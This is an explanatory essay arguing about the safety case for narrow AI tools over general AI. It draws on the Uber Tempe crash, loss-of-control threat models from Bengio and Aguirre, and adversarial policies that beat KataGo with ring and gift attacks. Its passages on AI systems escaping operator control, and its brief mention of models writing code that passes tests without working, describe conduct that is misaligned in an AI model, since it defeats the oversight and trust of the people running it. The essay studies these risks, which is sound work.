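# The safety case for narrow AI tools over general AI when their competence region is uncertain

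## What do a tool's stated envelope and its competence region mean?

Narrow AI tools do one task or a small set of tasks, such as reading scans, folding proteins or playing Go. General AI attempts any task described to it in ordinary language, and some general systems act on their own over many steps. Many researchers and policy writers regard narrow tools as safer, partly because their makers can say what each tool is for and under what conditions people may use it. A tool's stated envelope is the written set of those conditions. Its competence region is the set of inputs on which it performs acceptably, by a given measure and threshold. A trained model learns its behaviour from examples, not from rules written by a programmer, so nothing guarantees that the envelope and the region match.

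### The Tempe collision

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo SUV, while a human operator sat in the driver's seat, ready in principle to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the events from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

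The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on, but it never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; clear of the car |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
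| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Two features of the design made the wrong labels harmful. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The software also did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for anyone away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a continuous record of the positions of something it had already labelled a pedestrian.

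The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the woman would have taken harder braking than its designers allowed, so it waited one second, a delay Uber had built in to filter out false alarms. Then it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The designers left such emergencies to the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening. Her last such glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

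The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and said Uber's poor safety culture contributed. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

Uber had written down where the system could run. In the Tempe area, it allowed tests at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads but not highways, in most weather short of heavy rain or snow, and at any hour. The system would switch on only along routes that Uber had mapped. The car met all of these conditions. The road was dry and had street lighting, and Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators also told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it.

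We can't infer how often finished tools fail from one crash of a prototype that everyone expected to make errors. Some of the fault lay in rules that engineers wrote around the learned components. But the case shows that a system can encounter an ordinary scene it cannot handle even when speed, weather, lighting and road type are all within its stated envelope.

### Narrow tools, general AI and safety cases

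The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines narrow AI as a system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. General-purpose AI, by contrast, can perform a variety of tasks. The Tempe system was narrow in this sense because, although driving takes many skills, it only drove a car along mapped routes.

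Relins and Birks (2026), writing about police use of AI in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing in the Age of General-Purpose AI*, say that a narrow system's output is bounded, such as a risk score or the probability that two faces match. Its makers therefore decide what counts as a right answer before they build it. A general model has no fixed task and will attempt anything a user can describe in words.

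Some products blur the line between narrow and general AI, because a company can give a general model an interface for a single job. Relins and Birks classify these products by the model rather than the interface, because the model keeps its traits in every product that uses it. On their account, an app that only summarises witness statements is general AI if it uses a general language model. That seems the right way to sort such cases here, since the interface alone does not show how the model will behave.

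A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A pump may be safe in a factory but unsafe on an oil rig, so a safety case for the factory does not cover the rig. Limiting the claim to a setting works well for physical parts. Engineers can design a part for a range of temperatures, for example, and a cheap sensor shows when the temperature leaves that range. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that the same approach carries over to trained models, whose real limits may not follow the categories people use to describe the world.

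### How makers state an envelope

For road vehicles, the standard term for the stated envelope is the operational design domain. It comes from SAE J3016, SAE International's vocabulary for driving automation, and means the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Standardland's *ODD*, an online glossary entry, gives two examples. One is a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. The other is a vehicle that keeps to a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

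An international standard, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, sets out a hierarchy of conditions that developers can combine to define such a domain. It applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of SAE's six-level scale, where a system drives itself only under limited conditions. A level 5 system could by definition drive anywhere, so its domain is unlimited.

The phrase "designed to function" refers to what the designers meant the system to do, so a system can have a precise operational design domain and still drive badly throughout it. Similarly, the ISO and SAE text *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* assigns the roles of driver and machine by design, not necessarily by actual performance.

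Evidence of performance has to come from elsewhere, usually the safety case. Under University of York guidance, developers should show that the vehicle drives safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a driver. Developers who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions may have to narrow the conditions.

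Medical devices have intended-use statements. The US rule defines a device's intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*). Their statements, the device's design or the circumstances of its distribution can show that intent. According to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017), the Food and Drug Administration first determines a device's intended use when it reviews the device before sale, and typically relies on the company's application, above all the draft label.

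As an invented example, the statement for an imaging tool might read "for use on frontal chest X-rays of adults, to flag a suspected collapsed lung for a radiologist to review." Regulators also ask for performance evidence, but the statement itself, like an operational design domain, expresses a purpose in words a clinician can apply.

### What makes a region of competence

A competence region has no meaning until someone picks a measure of performance and a threshold. Write *m(x)* for the tool's performance on inputs like *x*, and *t* for the lowest level that users will accept. The competence region is then

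$$C = \{x : m(x) \ge t\}.$$

The phrase "inputs like *x*" leaves open which inputs count as similar. A tool's answer on a single X-ray is either right or wrong, so a success rate requires a group of similar images, and people can group images in different ways.

Suppose a hospital tests the invented X-ray tool on 1,000 images, 900 from fixed machines and 100 from portable ones. The tool is right on 97 percent of the fixed-machine images and 70 percent of the portable ones, or 94.3 percent overall. If the threshold is 90 percent, a hospital that treats all the images as one group will conclude that the tool is competent on everything it sees, while one that separates the machines will put the portable images outside the competence region. Both groups would be inside the region at a threshold of 65 percent, and neither would be at 98 percent. The boundary also depends on the measure, since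 a tool may catch nearly every collapsed lung and still raise far too many false alarms.

Whether the system in the Tempe crash counts as competent also depends on the measure. It detected that something was there more than five seconds before impact, which passes a test of detection, but it failed to predict where that thing was going in time to stop.

In practice nobody knows *m(x)* for an input that the tool has not met before, so researchers use a stand-in. Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, give each new image an incompetence score, for example its distance from the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. They accept the images whose score falls below a cut-off:

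$$X(\alpha) = \{x : s(x) \le \alpha\}.$$

Here *s(x)* is the score and *α* is the cut-off. Raising *α* admits more images and generally lowers the accuracy on those admitted. In one illustration, a classifier trained on art, photographs and sketches was given cartoons. Of the cartoons displayed, it classified all nine low-scoring ones correctly but only two of the nine high-scoring ones.

The set *X(α)* is an estimate of the competence region, and sometimes a poor one. Müller and colleagues found that, across their 32 test tasks, using the scores to reject inputs did not always improve accuracy enough to justify the rejections.

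### Two ways for the envelope to be wrong

A failure region is a set of inputs inside the stated envelope on which the tool performs badly. The scene in Tempe was in one. For the hospital that demands 90 percent on each group, the portable X-rays would be too, because the invented label covers frontal chest X-rays of adults without mentioning the machine. People can follow the instructions exactly and still use the tool in a failure region, with no warning in the instructions.

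The opposite mismatch occurs when a tool is competent outside its stated envelope. If the makers of the image classifier had licensed it only for art, photographs and sketches, they would have ruled out cartoons that it labels correctly. This restriction would immediately make the tool less useful. Over time, users who find that a tool works beyond its stated limits probably also have a reason to stop taking those limits seriously.

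*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft must work. Its example is a learned component for take-off, with a written domain of Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so the written domain is too small if the component is to serve them too.

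They use "novelty" for data that fall inside the written limits but would fall outside if the limits included one more parameter. Some "outlier" data are the reverse, excluded only because a parameter is missing. Both terms compare a written domain with a better-specified one, which is not quite the same as comparing it with measured performance, but they do explain how a tool's stated envelope can differ from its competence region. A description in terms of altitude and speed cannot distinguish two take-offs that differ in some third respect, and Uber's list of speeds, roads and weather did not include people crossing between intersections.

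A maker can close the gap between a tool's stated envelope and its competence region by shrinking the envelope or expanding the region, and Uber did both after the crash. It shrank the envelope by limiting public testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It also rewrote the software to allow for people crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

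### Three meanings of "scope"

People who call a tool's scope narrow may mean that its task is small, that it handles few kinds of input well, or that it can do little harm. These properties vary independently. The Tempe system had the small task of driving a few mapped routes, but a gap in its competence remained after 50,000 runs, and it could kill someone because it controlled a heavy vehicle at 45 mph.

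Harm depends less on what a model gets right than on what it controls and what safeguards can limit the effects of its errors. Volvo had equipped the SUV with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. In a Volvo simulation reported by the NTSB, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a closed-course test by the British firm Thatcham Research also suggested that the braking would have helped. The woman might well have lived if Uber had left the braking on, even though this would not have corrected any of the labels in the table above.

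The three meanings also diverge for general AI, but in the opposite direction. A general model that drafts letters for a clerk to check can do a very wide range of tasks but, in that role, has little power to hurt anyone. If the same model can send the letters, move money and run code unsupervised, it could do more harm, though its competence is unchanged. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it.

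## Why are narrow tools held to be safer than general AI?

People who prefer narrow tools to general AI usually rely on one or more of four claims. A fixed task lets developers measure how often a tool goes wrong. A short list of permitted actions limits the damage when a tool does go wrong. A system without broad abilities is unlikely to escape human control. Simple systems suit the methods engineers already use for other dangerous machinery. These claims often appear together but rest on different facts, so someone could be sure that a face-matching program will never escape human control and still have no idea how often it names the wrong person.

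### A fixed task makes errors measurable

Relins and Birks claim that narrow tools are safer than general AI in policing, where forces have long used narrow AI to match faces, map likely crime and predict reoffending. Vendors and governments now promote general models for drafting reports and summarising intelligence. Official guidance on AI tends to include questions about accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability, and Relins and Birks argue that anyone who builds a narrow tool has to do much of the work needed to answer them.

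To build a tool that predicts reoffending, for example, developers first decide what counts as a correct prediction. They then collect past cases with known outcomes and train the model to reduce the gap between its predictions and those outcomes. Measuring the same gap on cases kept out of training gives an error rate. The tool will sometimes be wrong, so it matters how often, in which direction and with what consequences.

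Developers can calculate a narrow tool's error rate separately by ethnicity, gender or age. If the rate is higher for one group, they can look for gaps in the training data or give that group's cases more weight. They can also vary the inputs to see which ones change the prediction, which sometimes reveals that the model relies on a coincidental pattern in the data. Because the output is only a score or a label, a police force can say what the tool contributed to a decision and who is responsible for acting on it.

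Many narrow tools perform the same task, so a weakness that researchers find in one facial recognition system is a warning to buyers of another. Narrow tools are also slow and expensive to build, which leaves regulators with fewer of them to examine. Relins and Birks cite the record of narrow tools in criminal justice as proof that such tools are not always safe.

Proponents of narrow tools argue that general models lack these advantages. A summary of a witness statement can contain only true sentences and still mislead by omission, and no answer key settles which omissions matter. Automated checks may also miss problems. Proponents cite tests by Rein, published in 2025, in which general models wrote code that passed its automated tests but was often unfit for use. An error rate doesn't capture bias in wording, such as when a model calls one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed".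 A general model will also justify any answer fluently, though the justification may have little to do with how it reached the answer.

A narrow tool's output is also easier for people to review. A detective who receives a face match can weigh it against other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time of the crime, without checking how the tool works. When a general model writes the whole analysis, a reviewer can find its mistakes only by redoing the analysis, so the model saves no work.

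Relins and Birks recommend that public services choose a narrow tool whenever one could solve the problem and the service has the data, methods and expertise to build it. They expect that narrow tools often won't be viable, because the data don't exist, the task is too new or the cost is too high. In those cases, they say, the agency should record why it needs a general model. If a general model performs even one step, such as extracting details from a report for a narrow tool to score, they would treat the whole system as general. They would also pause operational use of general AI in policing until researchers can evaluate it on specific police tasks.

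This claim depends on some knowledge of the competence region, though not complete knowledge. Relins and Birks call a narrow tool's uncertainty "characterized" because it comes with an error rate, a known direction of failure and a literature on how performance degrades. A description of the task cannot provide these facts about performance. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a book that argues for moving beyond narrow AI, calls the behaviour of narrow systems "statistically characterizable, auditable, and certifiable", but only on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

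A little arithmetic shows why the condition matters. Suppose a tool has error rate $e_g$ on inputs of kind *g*, which make up a share $p_g$ of everything it receives. Its overall error rate is

$$E = \sum_g p_g e_g.$$

The invented X-ray tool described earlier had error rates of 3 percent on fixed-machine images and 30 percent on portable ones, so *E* was 5.7 percent when one image in ten was portable. In a hospital that takes half its images on portable machines, the same tool doing the same task would be wrong 16.5 percent of the time. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and the inputs it receives in use. The hospital could predict the higher figure if it knew both error rates, but not from the average alone.

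### Limited actions bound the harm

A tool that makes many mistakes can still do little damage if it has little power to act on them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. The paper mainly warns against general agents and proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that statements about the world are true without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also accept that some narrow agents might be safe to run.

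They describe agency as a matter of degree on three dimensions:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system.
- Goal-directedness is its tendency to favour some outcomes over others, as a chess program favours winning over losing.
- Intelligence is its ability to learn, reason and use what it knows.

Developers can limit an agent's intelligence by training it on data for a single task, or by distilling it from a general model, which means training a new model to copy part of what the general one does. They can also limit its affordances, the actions available to it, to those its speciality requires. A driving system would control only a car, and a drug-discovery system only its laboratory robot. Bengio and colleagues also suggest shortening the period over which an agent can plan, and having a separate AI check proposed actions and block harmful ones.

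In its simplest form, the argument for limiting actions does not mention accuracy at all. Let *A* be the set of actions a tool can take, and let *h(x, a)* be the harm that action *a* does in situation *x*. Whatever action *f(x)* the tool chooses,

$$h(x, f(x)) \le \max_{a \in A} h(x, a).$$

Removing an action from *A* can lower the right-hand side but never raise it, even if the tool always makes the worst available choice. This is why the letter-drafting model described earlier could do little harm while a clerk checked its letters, but could do more once it was able to send them and move money.

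To limit harm by restricting a tool's actions, people need to know which actions are permitted and what those actions can do in the setting where the tool runs, but they do not need to know its competence region. The permitted actions may still cause serious harm, as the Tempe crash showed. Restricting a driving system to steering, accelerating and braking prevents harms such as sending fraudulent emails, but engineers must still find another way to prevent collisions.

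Bengio and colleagues say only that a narrow agent might be safe to operate if its limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough. They do not think narrowness removes that risk entirely, and they warn that several narrow AIs could collude.

### Loss of control takes a combination of abilities

Writers who worry about catastrophe are most concerned about loss of control. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wants governments to stop companies from building systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts, at least until someone can show that such systems are controllable.

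Aguirre's argument starts from predictability. A top chess program will predictably play chess, even though nobody can predict its moves well enough to beat it. A narrow system therefore has predictable scope and behaviour, though its results may surprise people. A general system can be unpredictable in its scope, behaviour and results. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, developed many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre thinks people could not control such a system if it also acted on its own and outperformed them, because they could neither understand nor predict it.

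The danger is much smaller when a system lacks one of the three properties. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at one scientific task but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower works unattended but can only mow. Even a self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control. It might crash, but it could not copy itself to another computer or talk its owner out of switching it off.

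Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They claim that a system needs affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of these would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. They don't list generality separately because they treat narrow training as a limit on intelligence.

*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a language model with very little generality that specialises in Timoshenko beam analysis, a way of calculating how beams bend. When researchers asked it about history, literature or general physics, it repeated itself and failed to answer coherently. Developers can also try to make a general model narrower. In machine unlearning, they train the model to suppress its abilities in a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons. This sacrifices some legitimate uses, and further training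 can often restore the abilities.

Aguirre turns the three properties into a scheme for regulation:

| Properties in which the system is strong | Requirements before training | Requirements before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| One | None | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
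| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees such a bound, plus measures such as a permanent kill switch |

A further tier prohibits any model that exceeds a set amount of computing power. Under this scheme, AlphaFold is strong in one property, and a self-driving car that matched expert drivers would be strong in two. Narrowness would also reduce a developer's legal risk. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would be liable for harm even without proof of fault. A developer could avoid this strict liability with an approved safety case showing that its system had a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.

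Aguirre calls tool AI as a whole "probably manageable", but he accepts that tools can be dangerous. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger; the chainsaw is dangerous, but not inherently unsafe in the way the tiger is. He would put an expert virology AI in a higher tier even if it were narrow and took no actions. He grants that narrow systems may fail in unusual cases, and that driving, though nominally a narrow task, takes extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably enough. He also warns that greatly increasing any one property tends to increase the others.

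His category of tool AI is wider than narrow AI, since it can include general models that stay near human level and under guaranteed human control. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, makes a similar distinction in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, which defines tool AI as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He would let companies develop and sell any such tool that met national safety standards, with light rules for low-risk tools and strict ones for tools that could do great harm. Artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, would not qualify because nobody knows how to control it. Its developers, like a drug company awaiting approval, could not yet sell it.

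To support the claim about loss of control, people need to know the system's task and be confident that it has no significant abilities beyond that task, but they don't need to know its competence region within the task. An engineer who doesn't know which road scenes confuse a driving system can still be sure that it won't write a computer virus.

The standards both men propose for tools require more. For autonomous tools, Aguirre wants a numerical estimate of the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. *The Hopium Wars* gives the example of jet engines, whose makers must currently show a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. An AI developer could not produce a comparable figure without knowing how its tool performs on the inputs it will receive.

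### Simpler systems suit established safety engineering

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises the first International AI Safety Report, the predecessor of the 2026 edition described earlier, for treating safety largely as a matter of making models more reliable. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, a branch of engineering that manages hazards in machines together with the people and organisations around them.

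Reliability is a property of a component, such as an AI model, while safety is a property of the whole system, including the model's operators, their instructions and the setting. Each can exist without the other. A facial recognition system may work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority. Airlines use weather models safely even though the forecasts are sometimes wrong, because fresh measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes. Engineers who take this view therefore start with the harms the whole system must avoid and work down to what each component must do.

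General AI makes that work harder because of what Dobbe calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel, so its makers keep adding functions until nobody fully understands what the program should or should not do. When problems appear, commercial pressure encourages them to add another layer of software instead of revisiting the design. Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case, since even its developers cannot explain much of what happens inside a large model. Companies then build products on other companies' models, which separates the people who write the software from those who know the hospital or factory where it will run.

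Filters and extra training may make such a model more reliable, but in his view they cannot by themselves establish that it is safe. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. For many safety-critical settings, he recommends lower-complexity models, or other solutions, that are "more amenable to systems engineering". This favors simple models, but a tool with one task can still contain a very complicated one.

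*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* gives a related reason to prefer narrow systems. Their inputs and outputs are well defined, so engineers can test each system separately, combine it with others and replace it without redesigning everything around it. This is harder with a system that keeps changing its own behaviour, because the other parts depend on that behaviour being predictable.

Engineers can support this fourth claim without a perfectly reliable model or a full account of its competence region, but they need to know the setting, the outputs the model could produce and what the rest of the system will do with each of them. If the surrounding system makes every wrong output harmless, they don't need to know which inputs cause the errors. If the design relies on certain errors being rare, or on a person noticing them, they need evidence about how often those errors occur and whether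 people catch them.

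## How far do real competence regions depart from stated ones?

Evidence about a tool's errors is usually an average over many test cases. Programs that play Go and programs that predict protein structures have excellent averages, but researchers have found failure regions in both that nobody could infer from a description of the task.

### KataGo and the circular group

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty intersection next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a free program published in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. Before moving, it also searches ahead through likely continuations. Programmers measure this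 search in "visits", and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

KataGo has no intended-use statement, but its task implies that it is meant to handle any position that legal play can reach. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to beat KataGo, in order to find legal positions that it handles badly. These opponents could only place stones or pass, like any other player, so every position in their games was reached by legal play.

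Each adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It predicted KataGo's replies during search by running positions through KataGo's network, but it could not inspect the network's weights. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so the researchers started each one against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

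The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo was using, and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. Because this could be seen as a technicality about scoring, they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

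They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then captures the whole ring. This works with or without the patch. The adversary's results against the unpatched version were as follows.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
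|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary won despite being bad at Go. Human amateurs beat it easily, and KataGo beats human professionals. KataGo's estimates of its own chance of winning were also no useful warning. They stayed above 99 percent for most of a typical lost game and often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

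Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer. On a public server, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the researchers. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way. Because a person can learn and reuse the strategy, the failure region must cover many positions. Yet enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

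### New weaknesses after retraining

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped beating the retrained networks, at least in tests with low search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against them, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

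Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would last. They began with KataGo's December 2023 network, which had received over twice as much of this special training. One new adversary beat the network in 91 percent of games at 512 visits, although it plays at a superhuman level with only 64. Training the adversary took 6 percent as much computing power as training the network.

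This opponent used what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, which does not involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where it would normally take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

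The gift attack works less well when KataGo searches more. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also requires more precision against deeper search and is difficult for people to learn. Pelrine's recorded win with it was against KataGo at a single visit.

The December 2023 network also remained vulnerable to rings. Another adversary used them to win 65 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study, reports in *Beyond the Board* that this adversary won 27 percent at 65,536 visits. KataGo's developer added examples of both new attacks to the training data in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues responded with another ring-building adversary, which won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

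The researchers also ran their own arms race. For nine rounds, they trained a copy of KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the improved copy. Given a modest amount of search, each copy learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it had trained on. The final copy still lost 81 percent of games at 512 visits to a new adversary that took less than 5 percent as much computing power to train. That adversary won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder, but the last adversary from the arms race won 42 percent even at 65,536 visits.

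KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness might come from its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge a group that stretches around a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search it reached the level of top human players, but it lost 78 percent of its games to an adversary adapted to it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues consider this hybrid more robust but still vulnerable to rings.

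Self-play is the one cause the researchers still suspect. A program that plays only copies of itself probably sees few large rings under attack, so it gets little practice at judging them. To a human player, the rings in the various attacks differ only slightly, and the attacks are all about equally easy to defend against. The retrained networks coped with the rings they had practised on but failed on others. Retraining therefore changed KataGo's competence region, but nobody could describe the new boundary in terms a Go player would use.

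These win rates apply to particular networks, the newest from May 2024, and are weak evidence of how often an attack would beat KataGo today. But the general problem remains. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) still lists the KataGo exploits among the known imperfections of programs that learn in this way.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) shows one way that self-play can teach errors. It examines two small games in which a computer can work out the correct result of any position. During training, programs sometimes won from positions that were lost against perfect play, because the opponent, a copy of the same program, failed to exploit them. The network then learned from the win as though the position had been good. Results from two small games can't establish that the same thing happened with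 rings in Go, but they show that a program can play at a superhuman level without playing perfectly.

KataGo is still extremely strong in normal play. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Commentators had thought even one win would be a success for him. In the deciding game he avoided fights and steadily secured territory, which doesn't sound like a ring attack. Using the ring attack, Pelrine could beat an older version of KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone advantage.

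### Proteins that resemble the training data

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs are small molecules that bind to a pocket in a protein, so drug designers want to know exactly how the molecule, or ligand, will sit in the pocket, which is called its pose. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, is a co-folding model, a program that predicts the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together.

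*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 percent of ligands correctly on a standard test, compared with 38 percent for the best earlier program. When users told the programs where the binding pocket was, AlphaFold 3 placed 93 percent correctly, and a conventional program that calculates physical forces placed about 60 percent.

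Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested whether programs that predict protein–ligand structures are accurate on unfamiliar cases. They collected 2,600 protein–ligand systems from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. All the systems appeared after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for the four programs tested (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1). Each program made 25 predictions per system, and the researchers scored the one with the highest confidence.

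A prediction had to pass two tests to count as a success. One was the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between the predicted and real positions of the ligand's *N* atoms, after aligning the two binding sites:

$$\mathrm{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{r}_i - r_i \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\hat{r}_i$ is the predicted position of atom *i* and $r_i$ is its position in the experiment. The deviation had to be below 2 ångströms (2 ten-billionths of a metre). The other test, LDDT-PLI, gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the prediction reproduces the distances between the ligand's atoms and nearby protein atoms. That score had to exceed 0.8, which ruled out predictions with a well-placed ligand in a badly modelled pocket.

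To measure how familiar a system *x* was, Škrinjar and colleagues compared it with each system *z* in the training data and kept the best match:

$$S(x) = 100 \times \max_{z}\; o(x,z)\,c(x,z).$$

The overlap *o* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the two ligand poses coincide in volume and chemical features. The coverage *c* is the fraction of the residues around the ligand in *x* that line up with residues around the ligand in *z*. A high similarity score requires both a similar pose and a similar pocket. For example, if two poses overlap by 0.8 but only half the pocket lines up, the similarity is 40.

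All four programs succeeded more often as this similarity rose. Their errors were mostly in placing the ligand, even in pockets that closely resembled ones from training. The proteins were rarely the problem, since AlphaFold 3 modelled the pocket well in 92 percent of cases.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar systems are simply harder to predict by giving a physics-based program the correct shape of each protein. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity. They also tried copying the ligand's pose from the most similar training system. For familiar systems, this crude method came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy when they judged success by RMSD alone.

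Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, was trained on more than 25,000 additional entries from the archive. More of the test systems therefore resembled its training data, but it did no better than Boltz-1 on systems that still did not resemble it.

### Why the usual tests of novelty miss the boundary

A program may do well on a test because it saw something similar in training, so developers try to separate out the cases that don't resemble the training data. The validation of AlphaFold 3 used a threshold of 40 percent for sequence identity, the share of residues that match when two protein chains are lined up. For ligands, it used a threshold of 85 percent fingerprint similarity. A chemical fingerprint records which small structural fragments a molecule contains, and the similarity of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number found in either.

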